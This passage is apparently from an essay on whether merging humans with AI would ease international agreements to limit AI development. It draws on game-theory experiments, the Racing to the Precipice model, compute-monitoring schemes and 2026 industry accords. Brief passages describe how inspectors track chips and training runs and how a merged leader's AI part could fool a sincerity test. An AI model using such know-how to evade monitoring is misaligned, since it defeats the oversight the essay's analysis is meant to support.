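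Those players did not know each other's scores. Merged negotiators would usually know whether the other side was merged, and that knowledge can harm cooperation. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2023), 100 people played the prisoner's dilemma, and some could see their own score and their partner's approximate score. When players could see that they had outscored their partner, the odds that they would open by cooperating fell by almost 80 percent, or about 12.5 percentage points. The effect grew with the gap between the scores. In a second game, where both players wanted an agreement but preferred different ones, high scorers who could see the scores pushed harder for the outcome they preferred. They stopped doing so when the less favoured player stood to get much less.

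The participants were students playing for about 12 to 23 euros, and the cleverest were well within the normal human range. They also saw what their partner had done as soon as the round ended. Two governments bound by an AI treaty would not have such perfect detection. The experiments make it plausible that augmented people would keep a good agreement more reliably among themselves, but they give less reason to expect one between augmented people and everyone else.

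### Racing to the precipice

In the two-builder game, each builder chooses only whether to build, but real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which caution slows a team down. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

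A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

The table applies the model's formulas to a case with *µ* = 2, meaning that the possible range of capability is twice the advantage a team could get by dropping every precaution.

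| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams are more hostile to each other, and usually when there are more teams. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cannot take many precautions without risking its lead.

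Augmentation could lower the risk by making the teams less hostile to one another. It could also lower it by widening the gaps between their abilities, because cutting corners would then be less likely to change who won. But if every team merged with much the same AI, those gaps would narrow and the race would become more dangerous. Making everyone a better strategist would not help, because the model already assumes that every team calculates perfectly.

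The model doesn't include a treaty, so its warning about information applies to what teams know of each other's abilities, not to whether anyone is keeping a promise. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is obeying the rules might also reveal that the rival is only a few weeks behind. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build. They suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or combining their projects, and that agreements might let them avoid the race altogether.

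### Reading leaders' minds

Shulman has suggested that brain interfaces might build trust more directly, by letting American and Chinese leaders verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. He thought this sort of mind-reading might be important.

Even a fairly unreliable test could change a decision. Suppose 90 percent of sincere leaders pass it, and so do 10 percent of liars. A government that gave its rival a 20 percent chance of being sincere would raise that to 69 percent after a pass. In the version of the game where building carries an even chance of disaster, the government would hold back if it thought its rival was more than one-third likely to do the same, so a pass would be enough.

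No existing device can test whether a leader is sincere. The paralysed man's speech implant works because he cooperates and because its software was trained on his brain activity. A sincerity test would have to work on people who might try to defeat it, and researchers would struggle to collect confirmed examples of leaders lying about treaties to train it on. Neither country would trust a device the other had made, and a device good enough to reveal a lie might also reveal military secrets. A merged leader might also use their AI part to fool the test. Even a well-meaning leader could do this if they believed a lie would protect their country.

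A perfect test would show only what one person sincerely intended that day. Leaders lose elections and change their minds. They may also not know about a secret project, and officials who knew about the test would have good reason to hide the project from them. A president's sincerity would also reveal little about private companies.

Testing engineers might be more useful than testing leaders. If 50 people worked on a hidden project and inspectors tested a random 5 percent of all AI engineers, they would have a 92 percent chance of testing at least one of the 50. But governments would have to force thousands of people to have their thoughts read, which many would find worse than intrusive inspections of data centres.

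### Catching and stopping an unmerged builder

The rules would have to apply to AI builders who had never merged with AI and did not want to cooperate. Computing hardware is probably the easiest thing to monitor, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that house them use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, require owners to declare large training runs, and visit data centres to check that the chips were there and being used as declared.

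Even small errors in the register could matter. If the world had 20 million such chips and inspectors lost track of 0.5 percent, the missing 100,000 could be enough for a serious secret project. If better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, and eventually many ordinary businesses.

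Detection also has to happen in time. Suppose inspectors visit every three months, and each visit has a 20 percent chance of uncovering a secret project. A project that took a year would face four visits and a 59 percent chance of discovery, which is just enough for deterrence in the two-builder game. If better AI cut the work to six months, the chance would fall to 36 percent. Inspectors would have to work faster as AI development sped up. Discovering a project after it had succeeded might be useless, since the finished AI could help its owner resist any penalty.

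Once inspectors found a violation, governments would have to penalise the violator. They could stop selling it chips, restrict its trade, disable its data centres with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb them. All of these would harm the enforcers to some degree, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a war. If governments carried out the penalty only 70 percent of the time, the probability of detection would have to exceed 71 percent, rather than 50 percent, to make building unprofitable. If they carried it out half the time or less, even perfect detection would not be enough.

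Augmented people could help with much of this, for example by designing chips that record their own use or by spotting suspicious electricity consumption. Aligned AI might do some of that work without them. Neither would do much about a government's reluctance to risk a war, and that reluctance may be sensible. Monitoring new training runs would do nothing about models that people had already downloaded.

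### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

AI companies found it hard to hold back alone in 2026. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Refusing to pause alone is the rational choice in the two-builder game, because a company that stops alone gets 0 while its rival gets 4. By June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

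On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. It said that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it together, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argued for laying this groundwork early, because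 people might be unable to coordinate by the time they needed it.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on it.

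The agreement that followed was much weaker than a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with officials on some deadlines. By the end of 2026, they would hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models, and by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls.

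Auditors could make breaches of the accord easier to detect, but the accord has no legal penalty, and in the game even perfect detection deters nobody if the penalty is zero. A public breach might still drive away a company's customers or lead to regulation. The accord covers how companies control their models but does not limit how capable those models may become. Developers outside the United States have not signed it.

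After Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides expected the next exchange by November. A channel like this could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and arms control agreements have often begun with less. But it commits neither country to any limit that inspectors could check.

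Anthropic then chose on its own to slow down slightly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the aim was to strengthen safety and alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

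The delay is evidence against the bleakest reading of the game, in which no company ever gives up an advantage unless others do the same. But the delay is small. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks, and Anthropic would lose less progress than that because its smaller research projects continued. UA.News notes that the company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so it could probably afford to wait. Amodei did not think voluntary measures were enough. He wanted a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model.

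### Intelligence or interests

The events of 2026 suggest that interests are a larger obstacle to agreeing on limits than a lack of intelligence. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" understood the problem well enough to describe it in a few sentences, and some of them run the companies that are racing. Those companies kept racing because stopping alone would hurt them. Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and reported that American companies and officials feared losing their lead to China. A more intelligent executive would have the same competitors and shareholders, and would probably find better ways to serve those shareholders.

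Still, some apparent clashes between interests are disagreements about facts. In the two-builder game, if a disaster leaves both sides with 0, a government that expects its rival to hold back should build only if it puts the risk of disaster below 25 percent. If a disaster were worth −10 instead, the threshold would be about 7 percent. Two officials who want the same things could therefore disagree about a treaty because one thinks the risk is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 50 percent. People with better judgement might settle how large the risk is. But they might conclude that it was low, and augmentation would then make an agreement less likely.

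Part of the problem is technical. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Better instruments can make an agreement possible even if the governments' interests have not changed. Augmented engineers might do more for a treaty than augmented diplomats could if they invented a way to check what a chip was doing without exposing its owner's secrets.

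Augmented humans would still need time to agree on limits. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. An augmented minister might understand a draft treaty in an hour, but legislatures would still have to debate and ratify it, and most of their members might not be augmented.

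Intelligent negotiators can also change what the parties stand to gain. Suppose only one of the two governments can build the AI, and it would get 4 by building or 3 by holding back. The other government could offer it 1.5 to hold back. The first government would then get 4.5 instead of 4, and the second would get 1.5 instead of 0. Both would be better off, provided inspectors could confirm that the first government had not built the AI. However, if 20 companies or countries could build it, each could demand the same payment, and some might start a project just to get paid.
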